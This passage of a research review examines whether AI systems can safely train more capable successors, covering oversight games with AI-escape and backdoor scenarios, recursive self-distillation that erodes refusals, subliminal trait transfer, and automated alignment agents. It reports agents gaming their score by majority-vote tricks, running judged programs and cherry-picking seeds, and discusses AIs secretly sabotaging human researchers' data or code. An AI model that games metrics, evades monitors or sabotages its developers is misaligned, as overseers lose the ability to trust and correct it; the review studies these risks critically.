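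- the agent's estimate of how good its later choice will be is at least as high as if it had already worked out the best one.

Given these assumptions, the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. The result is consistent with the Vingean principle because the agent needn't know its later actions. But Demski and colleagues concede that the last assumption comes close to violating the principle. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

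Fairness is a strong assumption. It fails if a company examines B's internal workings and retrains any system that shows signs of deception, because B's success then depends on how B thinks as well as on what it does. Many safety researchers want this kind of inspection, but the theorems don't cover cases where it happens.

Logical induction, a framework that Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI published in 2016, fixes a different problem in the theory. Ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A logical inductor can be unsure of a mathematical statement it has not had time to work out, and it improves its estimates as it thinks longer. Its beliefs need not be perfectly consistent at any moment, as long as no easily found series of bets can exploit them. It can also have sensible beliefs about its own beliefs, which an agent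 needs to reason about its future decisions.

However, logical induction does not by itself produce an agent that can trust its successor. According to Demski and colleagues, a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which is a serious problem for a decision theory that relies on what the agent would have wanted at the start. Demski had earlier worked with Martín Soto on a version of UDT for this setting, but it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem. The 2025 paper ends with conjectures about what further conditions might be enough for such a theorem. Even if the conjectures are correct, Demski and colleagues expect the resulting theorems to be "still woefully unrealistic".

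### A chain of overseers as a series of games

Another approach is to try to measure how often oversight works, rather than guarantee that it will. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) models each handoff as a game between a Guard, the weaker, trusted system, and a Houdini, the stronger system that tries to defeat the oversight. If the Guard wins, the stronger system becomes the trusted Guard in the next game. This model assigns a probability to each step of the informal induction from A to B to C.

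Each player has an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. A Guard with rating E₁ beats a Houdini with rating E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Sides with equal ratings have an even chance of winning. A 400-point lead gives the stronger side odds of ten to one, so the weaker side wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues distinguish a model's skill at a particular game from its general ability, which they measure using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They assume that as general ability increases, skill at a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and then levels off once extra ability brings no benefit. For example, two players who never make a mistake at noughts and crosses will always draw, however intelligent they are. The researchers rate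 each model separately as the Guard and as the Houdini to see which role benefits more from general ability.

The tests used four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy through discussion and voting. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a working program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides the outcome.

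Engels and colleagues then used the measured ratings to estimate the chance that a whole chain of oversight succeeds when the final system is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. For each game, they chose the number of steps that gave the best result.

| Game | Success of the whole chain | What greater general ability does | Best number of steps as the gap widens |
|---|---|---|---|
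| Mafia | 13.5% | helps both sides, the Guard more | rises |
| Debate | 51.7% | helps the Guard, hardly affects the Houdini | rises |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | helps both sides, the Houdini more | two in a middle range, then one |
| Wargames | 9.4% | helps the Guard, hardly affects the Houdini | rises |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than chance, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The rates in the other games are much lower, but random play almost never wins those games. Success generally falls further as the final system becomes stronger, and in Debate it settles near 50%. This happens even in the three games where the Guard gains more from general ability than the Houdini does. A good Guard late in the chain cannot make up for a weak one at the start, because the Guards have to win every game.

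### How many steps are best

Using more steps to get from A to a far more capable system narrows the capability gap between each Guard and its opponent, but each added step is another game that a Guard could lose. The best number of steps depends largely on how well a Guard does against a Houdini of the same general ability.

The table below shows this for an invented case, using the formula from Engels and colleagues. The final system is 1,000 points above the first Guard, and both roles gain one point of skill for each point of general ability. The Guard's advantage is its lead over an equally capable Houdini.

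| Number of steps | No advantage | Advantage of 400 points | Advantage of 800 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 0.28% | 13.0% | 72.1% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 25.3% | 85.6% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 19.5% | 83.8% |
| 20 | practically 0 | 8.2% | 76.7% |

When the Guard has an 800-point advantage, moving from one step to five raises the chance of success from 24% to about 86%. This is considerable evidence that small steps make alignment easier, though 20 steps are worse than five. When the Guard has no advantage, a single step is best but still almost always fails. Engels and colleagues prove that this holds in general when both roles gain equally from ability.

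The paper also derives the best number of steps when the game strongly favours the Guard. It approaches D × ln(10)/400, where D is the total gap in general ability, or about one step for every 174 points. If losses are rare, the total risk is roughly the number of games times the risk in each. Shrinking the steps reduces the risk in each game steeply while they are still large, but once they are small, the extra game adds more risk than shrinking them further removes.

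An AI company releases new models when competition and research allow, rather than choosing the number of steps in this way, and the chain may go on well past the point where extra steps help. Even between systems of equal ability, an 800-point advantage for the Guard leaves a risk of about 1% in every game. The Guard would need a lead of about 1,200 points over the system it was checking to reduce this to the 0.1% in Clark's example. Each further 400 points would reduce the risk about tenfold.

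Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if a society goes through the whole process repeatedly, at intervals of τ, with a chance p of permanently losing control each time. They define a half-life, the time after which the chance of still being in control has fallen to one half:

half-life = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p).

If p is 1% and the process happens once a year, the half-life is about 69 years. If p is 10%, it is under seven years. Doubling the interval doubles the half-life, so a slower pace helps even if oversight does not improve.

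### What the success rates measure

In these games the researchers instruct every Houdini to defeat the oversight, so a success rate of 10% implies a 90% chance of losing control of the next model only if that model is certain to try to escape. If only one successor in 100 would try, and the chain stopped 10% of attempts, the chance of an escape would be 0.9%. The games measure how much protection oversight gives against a hostile system, which is only one factor in the per-handoff failure probability.

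The hostility is also artificial. A model prompted to play a villain may behave quite differently from one that has acquired hostile aims through training. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis did better mainly because they wrote more programs that worked. Among working programs, the stronger models were no better at hiding the fault, so the result gives less reason to fear growing skill at deception than the ratings alone do. In Wargames, the narrator affected the results in ways that have little to do with oversight. It kept introducing a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, whom the AI tries to manipulate in 12% of the transcripts.

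Engels and colleagues measured only single games. They obtained the figures for whole chains by extending the fitted lines and multiplying, which assumes that no rating levels off and that the steps are independent. If a Guard misses a fault in B because both have the same blind spot, B may miss it in C as well. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also old. The figures are much more useful for showing how one could estimate the risk than as estimates for the systems of late 2026.

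### From idealised agents to trained networks

The tiling theorems assume that an agent knows its own decision rule, which isn't true of today's systems. When A trains B, it adjusts a huge number of numerical weights until B performs well, and neither A nor anyone else can state the rule by which B then decides. The theorems therefore don't show that such a system would preserve its goals. The Löbian obstacle also doesn't show that such a system couldn't justifiably trust a successor, since people trust one another, and sometimes programs, without proof.

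The difficulty that Löb's theorem exposes has an informal counterpart. Suppose A judges B by standards that A acquired in training, and reports that these standards are sound. The report is weak evidence, because A would probably make it whether or not they were. Outside evidence, such as a test whose answer A didn't know or an inspection by people who use different methods, is worth more. This is an analogy, not a consequence of the theorem, because A's judgement is not a formal system.

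An agent that accepts good but inconclusive evidence about B, rather than demanding proof, avoids the Löbian obstacle but reintroduces some chance of error at each handoff. Whether the risk accumulates over successive handoffs depends on how far the errors share a cause and how quickly the chance of error shrinks. The tiling theorems don't resolve either question.

Existing self-improving systems fall far short of these guarantees. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) with Hyperagents, a system in which one agent can edit both another agent and its own improvement procedure. Some of the test tasks used security certificates that no outside authority had vouched for, so the editing agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code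 on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests.

Skipping certificate checks is a precise fault, so people can look for it in every new version. Formal methods are most likely to help with narrow properties like this, while the broader claim that B is aligned will need other evidence. The survey also finds that studies of systems that revise and reuse their own improvement procedure focus on capability gains, and less directly on whether safety constraints persist and human intervention still works.

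## Experiments on models trained by models

The certificate fault in Hyperagents survived because each version started with the previous version's instructions. Researchers have run several other experiments in which a model or model version helps train the next. Most use small models and none recreates the whole handoff from A to B, but they test things the theory leaves open, such as whether a safe model stays safe when it supplies its own training signal.

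### A model that is its own teacher

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher copy is given extra information in its prompt, such as feedback or an instruction, and the student copy is trained to give the same answers without that information. This can make the effect of a good instruction permanent. Meta used a related technique to make its Llama 2 models safer.

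The recursive version repeats the process, with each updated student serving as the next teacher. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* examines what this does to safety. Let x be a prompt, f the extra text and y the answer. In the variant with the strongest effects, the teacher writes y with f in view, and training then reduces

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ).

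Here π gives the model's probabilities for the next word fragment, and the sum runs over every position t in the answer. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. L is zero if the extra text makes no difference. In the other variant, the student writes the answer and the teacher only supplies its probabilities afterwards.

The researchers trained two open models with 14 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Phi-4, on only 20 prompts. All 20 were harmful requests, and before training both models refused or gave a safe answer every time. Each model then learned from its own safe answers with the extra text attached. This text was a fixed cue unrelated to the request, either "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Neither cue made the original models more willing to help with harmful requests.

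The trained models did not stay safe when tested on SORRY-Bench, a public set of 440 unsafe requests that includes none of the training prompts. With "Excellent" as the cue, compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3, averaged over three random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). With "I like Owls" as the cue, Phi-4 reached 89%. The rise was smaller when the student wrote the answers, though Qwen3 still reached 73% with that cue.

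A third cue, "Do not help with my request", served as a control. It lowered compliance or left it about the same, so repeated self-training does not always make a model less safe, and the direction of the change depends on the text that goes with it.

In the most informative comparison for a chain of AI systems, the researchers kept the original model as the teacher throughout. The student again trained on answers written with "Excellent" in view, but compliance did not rise. It also did not rise when the researchers only fine-tuned the models on the 20 safe answers. The damage required a teacher that changed along with its student, as each teacher does when A trains B and B trains C.

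This fits the earlier model of inherited errors, in which each successor inherits a share c of the existing error and adds a new amount d. A student with a frozen teacher can drift only as far as that teacher's cue takes it, but if the teacher changes too, the small shifts can add up. The results don't show whether the shifts only add up, as when c is 1, or whether each one enlarges the next.

The researchers tentatively suggest that the cue slightly changes the first few words of an answer and that recursion amplifies the change. Safety training often works mainly on those opening words, where a refusal begins, and the trained models had moved furthest from the originals there. But this does not explain why the small shifts add up to compliance rather than some other change, since the cues did not at first push the models towards compliance. The researchers call for a more thorough investigation.

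### How far the result extends

Harmful prompts were not needed to produce the effect, but randomly chosen harmless prompts did not produce it in preliminary trials, so the researchers searched for harmless prompts that would. They used answers from an already misaligned model to estimate how much one update on each prompt would favour compliant answers over safe ones, then trained on the highest-scoring prompts. They also tried mixtures and a set of the lowest-scoring prompts. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench when the teacher wrote the answers and the cue was "Excellent".

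| What the model trained on | Phi-4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (original model) | 26% | 31% |
| 20 harmful prompts | 94% | 97% |
| 5 harmful prompts and 15 random harmless ones | 90% | 72% |
| Harmless prompts with the highest scores | 70% | 83% |
| 20 harmless prompts with the lowest scores | 55% | 28% |

The fourth row shows that harmless-looking data can do harm, but not that it usually does, since few developers would search for the most damaging prompts. The last row is more worrying in one respect, because the researchers had hoped that choosing low-scoring prompts might serve as a rough safeguard, and it failed for Phi-4. That failure also seems to conflict with their observation that random harmless prompts are safe.

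In a more realistic version, another model played a friendly user who reacted to each answer. Its instructions were to accept refusals, and it began by praising them. Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 55%. When the simulated user instead stated a harmless style preference before the teacher answered, compliance rose to as much as 64%.

The effect also grew with size across six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The smallest became slightly safer, while the largest's compliance rate rose by 64 percentage points. If this trend continued, it would be a problem for a chain in which each successor is more capable. The researchers suggest that larger models respond more strongly to text in their prompts, so self-distillation has a larger change in behavior to train into them. But part of the trend arises because the smaller models complied more often to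 begin with and had less room to get worse. The results also come from one model family and one cue, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

All these figures describe the models near their worst. For each condition, the researchers discarded any model whose output had broken down, then selected the stage of training with the highest misalignment on a validation set. Further training eventually made the models repeat themselves or echo the cue. Compliance rates also overstate the harm somewhat. Qwen3 complied 83% of the time after training on the high-scoring harmless prompts, but it scored only 24% on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that grades how harmful an answer is.

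The rounds in this experiment are updates of one model, not new generations. Each update used a single prompt and answer, and the headline results came after about 80 updates for Phi-4 and 120 for Qwen3. Nobody pretrained a more capable model or tested each student before it became the teacher. A developer who ran SORRY-Bench between rounds would have seen the problem and could have gone back to an earlier version. Tests of ability alone would not have revealed it, because the models did as well as before at school mathematics and following instructions.

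A model that helps with dangerous requests has lost something its developers intended it to keep, so it is misaligned in the sense used here. But it is still doing what its user asks, which is not power-seeking. The experiment offers no evidence that the models acquired aims of their own, resisted correction or would sabotage a successor. It does refute the idea that a safe system must remain safe if it learns only from its own safe output.

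### Improvement cycles with safeguards

*SAHOO* reaches a much more reassuring conclusion. Over up to 20 cycles, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters improved its work by 18% on programming tasks, 17% on mathematics and 4% on questions that test truthfulness. The study reports that alignment remained stable, with drift well below the threshold at which the safeguards would have stopped the process.

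Whether this contradicts the self-distillation result depends on what the study calls drift. Its Goal Drift Index is a weighted average of four measures:

drift = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical.

The semantic part of the drift score converts two answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and computes (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, so answers with the same meaning score 0. The lexical part compares how often each word occurs, and the structural part compares features such as length and the use of lists. The distributional part tracks how recent answers as a group have moved from the starting point. Average drift was between 0.32 and 0.35 on the three kinds of task, below the threshold of 0.44.

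These mostly measure how much the text has changed since the first answer, which is a poor substitute for measuring alignment. "Delete the files only after a manager approves" and "Delete the files before a manager approves" have nearly the same words, length and layout. Replacing one with the other could be disastrous but might barely change the index, while replacing a wrong proof with a correct one might raise it much more. The index also takes the first answer as its standard. The study acknowledges that if the original model is misaligned, the index will measure how faithfully later answers preserve the misalignment.

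*SAHOO* adds direct checks on explicit constraints, which are better evidence because a program can reliably establish whether code is valid or imports a forbidden library. The checks were least successful on truthfulness, where 91 of the 170 violations were fabrications and 48 were cases of overconfidence. An aligned successor must be honest even where nobody has written a rule, so the weak results on truthfulness matter more for a handoff than the perfect results on code.

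The cycles also involve less than their name suggests. In each one, the researchers evaluated the model's answer and put the results into a new prompt asking for a better one. The paper calls the outcome an improved model but describes no change to the model's weights, so a fresh conversation would presumably start with the same Qwen3 as before. This is closer to revising a draft than to training a successor, and errors have little chance to build up from one task to the next.

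The study also does not show that the safeguards limited drift. It assumes that self-improvement without them would have drifted more, but did not run that comparison. Its reporting is unreliable in places. It gives the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer as 27.5% in one passage and 91.5% in another, and it describes the calibration sample as six tasks and later as 18.

In the paper's theoretical appendix, as in the earlier model of inherited errors, expected drift stays below a ceiling only if each cycle carries over less than all of the drift before it. The study doesn't use its data to estimate what share carries over.

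The drift index would probably have flagged the change in the self-distillation experiment, where short refusals turned into long, compliant answers. It works best on faults that visibly change the text, but a successor that had learned to conceal something would try to keep its answers looking normal.

### Traits that pass through innocent data

A teacher model can pass on a trait to a student model even when the teacher's output doesn't appear to express it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. According to *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, they found that a student acquires a teacher's trait, such as a fondness for owls, when trained on unrelated data the teacher generated, such as sequences of numbers or code.

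If A writes B's training data, people may try to protect B by reading the data and removing anything suspicious. Subliminal learning shows that this can fail, because the signal is not in the apparent meaning of the data. Other researchers have since shown how to select subsets of a dataset that transmit a trait in this way. An AI that wanted to pass on its values might therefore be able to do so without human reviewers noticing, and an AI with a flaw it didn't know about might pass it on by accident.

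Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when teacher and student had different base models, the pretrained networks that developers turn into finished products. A successor pretrained from scratch should therefore be much less exposed than a new version built on the same base model. Hidden transfer is plausible between two variants of one underlying model, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Having an unrelated model write the training data would reduce the risk, although that model would introduce faults of its own.

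Subliminal learning also requires a teacher that already has the trait. In progressive misalignment, the first teacher was safe and the unsafe behaviour emerged only over successive rounds. A chain of AI systems could both pass on existing faults and develop new ones.

A narrow fault in one model might also become a broad one in the next. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it misaligned on unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. If A writes code that skips security checks, as the Hyperagents did, and the company trains B on large amounts of it, B might become misaligned in ways unrelated to code. No one has reported this happening between two commercial generations, but the finding is a reason to treat small inherited faults as possible causes of larger ones.

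### Whether a model would align its successor to itself

One of the 4,174 test questions in *Alignment Pretraining* asks whether a model would use its influence over its successor to preserve its own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the question from a passage in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a system called Agent-4 has to work out how to align Agent-5 to Agent-4. Each question in the test offers an aligned action and a misaligned one that would help with many possible goals.

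The researchers wanted to know whether a model's choices depend on the text about AI in its training data. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total and described AI systems behaving either well or badly in situations like those in the test.

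On questions drawn from articles, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering lowered this to 31%, stories of bad behaviour raised it to 51%, and stories of good behaviour lowered it to 9%. The researchers had generated an average of about 2,800 such stories for each of these questions, so the model had a lot of practice. But the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on textbook questions without stories, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than the answers.

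The advantage remained after the later training that turns such a network into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the assistant trained on the good stories chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. It also scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on tests of general ability.

The experiments provide little evidence on the successor question. The headline results are averages, with no separate score for the choice between the official specification and the model's own values. Models of this size also could not align a real successor. A capable, misaligned model would have a strong incentive to pick the aligned option.

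The experiment is more useful as evidence about inheritance. Later generations will read a lot about how earlier ones behaved, including text the earlier ones wrote. If this reading shapes a model's behavior, A can influence B even when the two have different base models and nobody has asked A to help. Good behavior by early systems might then make later ones easier to align. But the influence is hard to predict. After the assistant training, the model that had read about bad AIs was better aligned than the one that had read ordinary text, and the researchers have no firm explanation. They also found that the good stories did not prevent emergent misalignment.

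### Whether AI systems can do the alignment work

The hopeful argument requires A to do good alignment research as well as to have good intentions. In Anthropic's April 2026 study, agents worked on a problem from a 2023 paper on weak-to-strong generalisation by Collin Burns and colleagues, in which a weak model's supervision of a strong one stands in for human supervision of a superhuman AI. The agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two people closed 23%.

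The score compares three results:

gap recovered = (strong model taught by weak model − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model).

If the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong one would get 80% after training on correct answers, the gap is 20 percentage points. If the strong model reaches 75% after training only on the weak model's labels, it has recovered three quarters of the gap.

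*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem for five days. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the strong student had four billion. The student's task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. Each agent started from a different hint, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others. The work cost about $18,000.

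The comparison between the agents and the two human researchers was uneven. The researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time, so some of their 97% may come from fitting that particular test. The methods' results on other tests are a better guide. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming, about twice the human result. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the programming results worse.

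When Anthropic tried one of the ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, performance improved by only half a point, which is within the range of chance. The two accounts differ on which idea this was. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, while Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap in the original test. They suspect that they did not draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, because they tried only a simple way of asking it to choose between answers. The result gives no support to the claim that such methods succeed at scale, though one trial of one idea can't show that they fail.

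The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge to see which ones worked. Some repeated their runs with different random seeds and kept the run that happened to score best. The researchers detected the hacks and disqualified those entries, but they found that limiting submissions prevented cheating only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

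These agents need not have been scheming, since they were given a number to increase and found ways to increase it. The same behavior would be a problem in a handoff, because an agent told to raise B's alignment score might do so without making B any more aligned. The researchers could catch the tricks because they understood the tasks and knew the correct answers, but if B is more capable than any person, there may be no known answers to check against.

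The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, moved from this artificial problem to faults that worry developers now, such as deception, flattery and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). Anthropic presents it as a continuation of the April work. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten of the faults they targeted, while largely preserving the models' general ability. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to audits in which another system questioned the model over many turns, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents with ideas from experienced researchers did not help them.

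This is the strongest experimental evidence so far that AI systems can do useful alignment work. Transfer to larger models is particularly relevant because the April method failed at it. However, the evidence shows that faults were reduced, not eliminated, and it covers faults for which people had already built good tests. It therefore bears mainly on handoff failures caused by mistakes that a known test would expose.

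### What it would take to measure a real handoff

None of these experiments measures the chance that a handoff between two frontier generations fails. The self-distillation experiments show that safety can decay under repeated self-training, but the experimenters chose the conditions and reported the worst stage, so the failure rate in their runs can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary development. The studies of automated research measure how much agents improve a model's scores, but they don't have the improved model align another one.

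*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* distinguishes three kinds of evidence, which concern a single update, what later versions inherit, and changes to the improvement process itself. To test a changed process, it proposes running the old and new processes from the same version, on equal budgets, and comparing the results. It also cites work in which a system's own acceptance scores rose while outside evaluation showed its output becoming less correct. A measurement of handoffs would therefore need a judge that the chain could not influence. According to another survey it discusses, there is still limited evidence that later systems can be repaired and then continue to improve.

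Researchers could test this directly with small models by running 100 separate chains of ten handoffs, in which each model helps train a freshly pretrained successor, and having outsiders look for misalignment at every step. If none of the 1,000 handoffs failed and all were independent, the failure rate per handoff would very probably be below 0.3%. If all the handoffs in a chain tended to succeed or fail together, the same result would support an upper limit of only about 3%.

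Such a test would be expensive, but a large AI company could afford it. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, so 1,000 of them would take 20 million hours and cost about $40 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The greater difficulty is that models of this size can't do much of the work of aligning a successor, and can't cause a catastrophe if they go wrong. The test would measure how often successors are misaligned among weak systems, and someone would still have to judge how many such failures would escape repair among powerful ones. Repeating the test at several sizes would show whether the rate falls as models become more capable, which matters more for a long chain than the rate at any one size.

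## Whether the chain of successors comes to an end

The total risk depends on both the risk per handoff and the number of risky handoffs. At Clark's 0.1% per handoff, a chain that stops after ten has about a 99% chance of survival. Risky handoffs might end because capability reaches a limit, AI systems decline to build successors they can't check, someone learns to preserve values exactly, or a single regime prevents everyone else from building more capable systems.

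### A limit to capability

The scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) notes in *ASI existential risk* that even a superintelligence would face constraints from physics, economics and computational complexity. Capability therefore can't grow forever on fixed resources. But a limit keeps the total risk small only if it is a few generations away. Suppose the limit is a million times A's capability on some measure, and each handoff carries a 0.1% risk. If each successor is twice as capable as the last, the chain reaches the limit in 20 handoffs and the total risk is about 2%. If each is only 10% more capable, the chain needs 145 handoffs and the total risk is about 13%. The shorter chain is not necessarily safer, though, because larger steps would probably be riskier.

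Society could also stop earlier, at a level where another generation isn't worth its risk. Let g be the fraction by which the next generation would improve the world, and p the chance that it ends in a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value. On average, building it is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × (1 + g) > 1.

If p is 0.1%, the gain must be slightly more than 0.1% to pass the test. If the first successor improves the world by 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the first seven handoffs pass and the eighth fails. If the gain instead shrinks more slowly, as 10% divided by the number of the handoff, the first 99 handoffs pass and the total risk reaches about 9%.

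The problem with this stopping rule is that the people who decide don't bear all the harm from a catastrophe. A company that gave the risk only a tenth of its proper weight would go on for 10 handoffs in the first case and 999 in the second. The total risk in the second case would then be 63%. Who decides therefore matters a great deal when benefits fall off slowly, but much less when they fall off quickly, because a selfish developer then stops nearly as soon as a responsible one.

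### Systems that decline to build a successor

Anthropic's June essay raised the hope that AI systems might be wise enough to halt development if they couldn't solve alignment. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives a reason to expect something similar even from an AI that cares nothing for people. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that the usual reason for people to fear superintelligence also applies to an AI considering whether to build its own replacement. A more capable AI may have goals that conflict with those of people or of the AI that built it, and it could get its way.

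Salib thinks an AI that tried to give its successor the same goal as its own would usually fail. Suppose developers train an AI with a formula that rewards it for making paper clips. The AI earns its rewards by bending metal and comes to value bending for its own sake. It then trains a successor with the same formula, but the successor finds that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but it is a dangerous failure by the first AI's standards. Researchers have observed this kind of mismatch, which they call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, and during training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest.

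To pass on its real goals, the AI would have to find them among billions of numerical parameters, which people can't yet do either. According to Salib, whether it improves itself anyway depends on the order in which AI learns to improve itself, recognise the risk of doing so, and align the result. It pauses if it recognises the risk before it can align a successor, but improves itself without a break if it learns to align first.

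Salib expects AIs to become able to recognize AI risk first, to improve AI second, and to solve alignment last, because most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any influence over it, which would give people time to solve alignment first. A more dangerous order is likely only if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, in which case people would probably solve it soon too.

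However, this argument supports only a pause, because Salib's AI resumes once it can align its successor. The pause lowers the risk of each later handoff but does not limit the number of handoffs. If the AI resumed as soon as it was 99.9% confident of success, and did the same at every later step, the chain would carry the same risk as in Clark's example.

Commenters on a shorter version of the paper objected that an AI can become more capable without putting a new mind in charge. It could run more copies of itself, obtain faster processors or train narrow tools. One suggested that it could use the gains from these safe improvements to verify riskier ones. Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but thought they were less likely to transform an AI's abilities. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents the opposing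 view that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, since greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Salib accepts that AIs have this incentive but adds a reason for them not to improve themselves, so the dispute is about which is stronger.

People may also keep building successors regardless of what the AI prefers. When Salib first posted the paper in May 2023, GPT-4 was a leading model but not very good at AI research. Since then, AI systems have taken over much more of the research, and METR's estimate suggests that progress has accelerated. This shows that companies keep developing more capable AI, but it is only weak evidence against the predicted plateau, because Salib had in mind agents that pursue their own goals, while today's models mostly do the research people assign them.

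Out of concern for people, an aligned A might decline to build B, but the company could still overrule it, retrain it or give the job to a less cautious model. A corrigible system in Christiano's sense would leave the decision to people. Salib suggests that a few capable AIs might stop human researchers by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code. An AI that did this would be misaligned even if the sabotage saved everyone, because it would be secretly defying its developers.

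### Exact copies of the original values

Human institutions change partly because people die and others with different views replace them, which need not happen with digital systems. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

The first requirement is to store the values without loss. A computer can keep several copies of each piece of data and go by the majority. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption before the next check. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03%, and with 11 it is about one in two billion. The copies must be in different places, since one meteorite could destroy everything in a building.

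A perfectly preserved text can still be ambiguous. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing whole minds, either AI systems or emulations of human brains, that can judge new cases.

A mind that keeps learning may change its values even if the computer makes no errors, so for a difficult decision the institution would start a fresh copy of the original and tell it only what it needed to know. It could also give several copies the facts in different orders and have them discuss the answer. If their verdicts depended on the order, something other than the original values would be influencing the decision. Systems doing everyday work would often be reset to an earlier, tested state, and other systems would supervise any that needed a longer memory.

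The institution corrects each system against the original rather than its immediate predecessor, which sets c to zero in the simple model of inherited errors. In the self-distillation experiments, keeping the original model as the teacher similarly prevented the loss of safety.

Finally, the institution must be powerful enough to stop anyone from destroying it or building a rival. Finnveden and colleagues consider a world in which one institution has uncontested military and economic dominance, and calculate that it could afford to have a loyal AI watch every person, although they doubt that it would need to. They are confident that it could store information and prevent disruption, but less confident that it could align its AI systems and exclude every source of drift. They argue that such stability is feasible, not that it is likely. In *Weak point in “most important century”* on Cold Takes,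 Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this century is unusually important, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### Whether an old copy can judge a far more capable system

Most of these safeguards compare a system with a less informed version of itself. The two are equally intelligent, so the less informed version can ask questions and should understand the answers. Suppose instead that a copy of A has to judge Z, which is as far beyond A as A is beyond a chess program. Z proposes a new kind of power plant. A can read a summary, but Z or a closely related system has to write it, and A can't tell whether it omits a fact that would have changed A's judgment. Several summaries would help only if the systems that wrote them did not share Z's faults.

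Finnveden and colleagues mostly avoid the problem of testing a system more capable than its testers, because they think roughly human-level AI is enough for lock-in. An institution that never improved its AI would never face that problem. If the institution did want stronger AI, they suggest making each new system only slightly more capable and using many testers to check it, but this brings back the chain of small handoffs.

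An old copy would still help detect slow drift, but not a sudden break caused by an ability A had never imagined. The institution would also need the power to act on a bad verdict. Salib points out that a successor whose goals had changed would not want to go back to the original, because it would want to keep its new goals. Exact copying therefore ends the chain mainly when it is combined with a decision to stop increasing capability.

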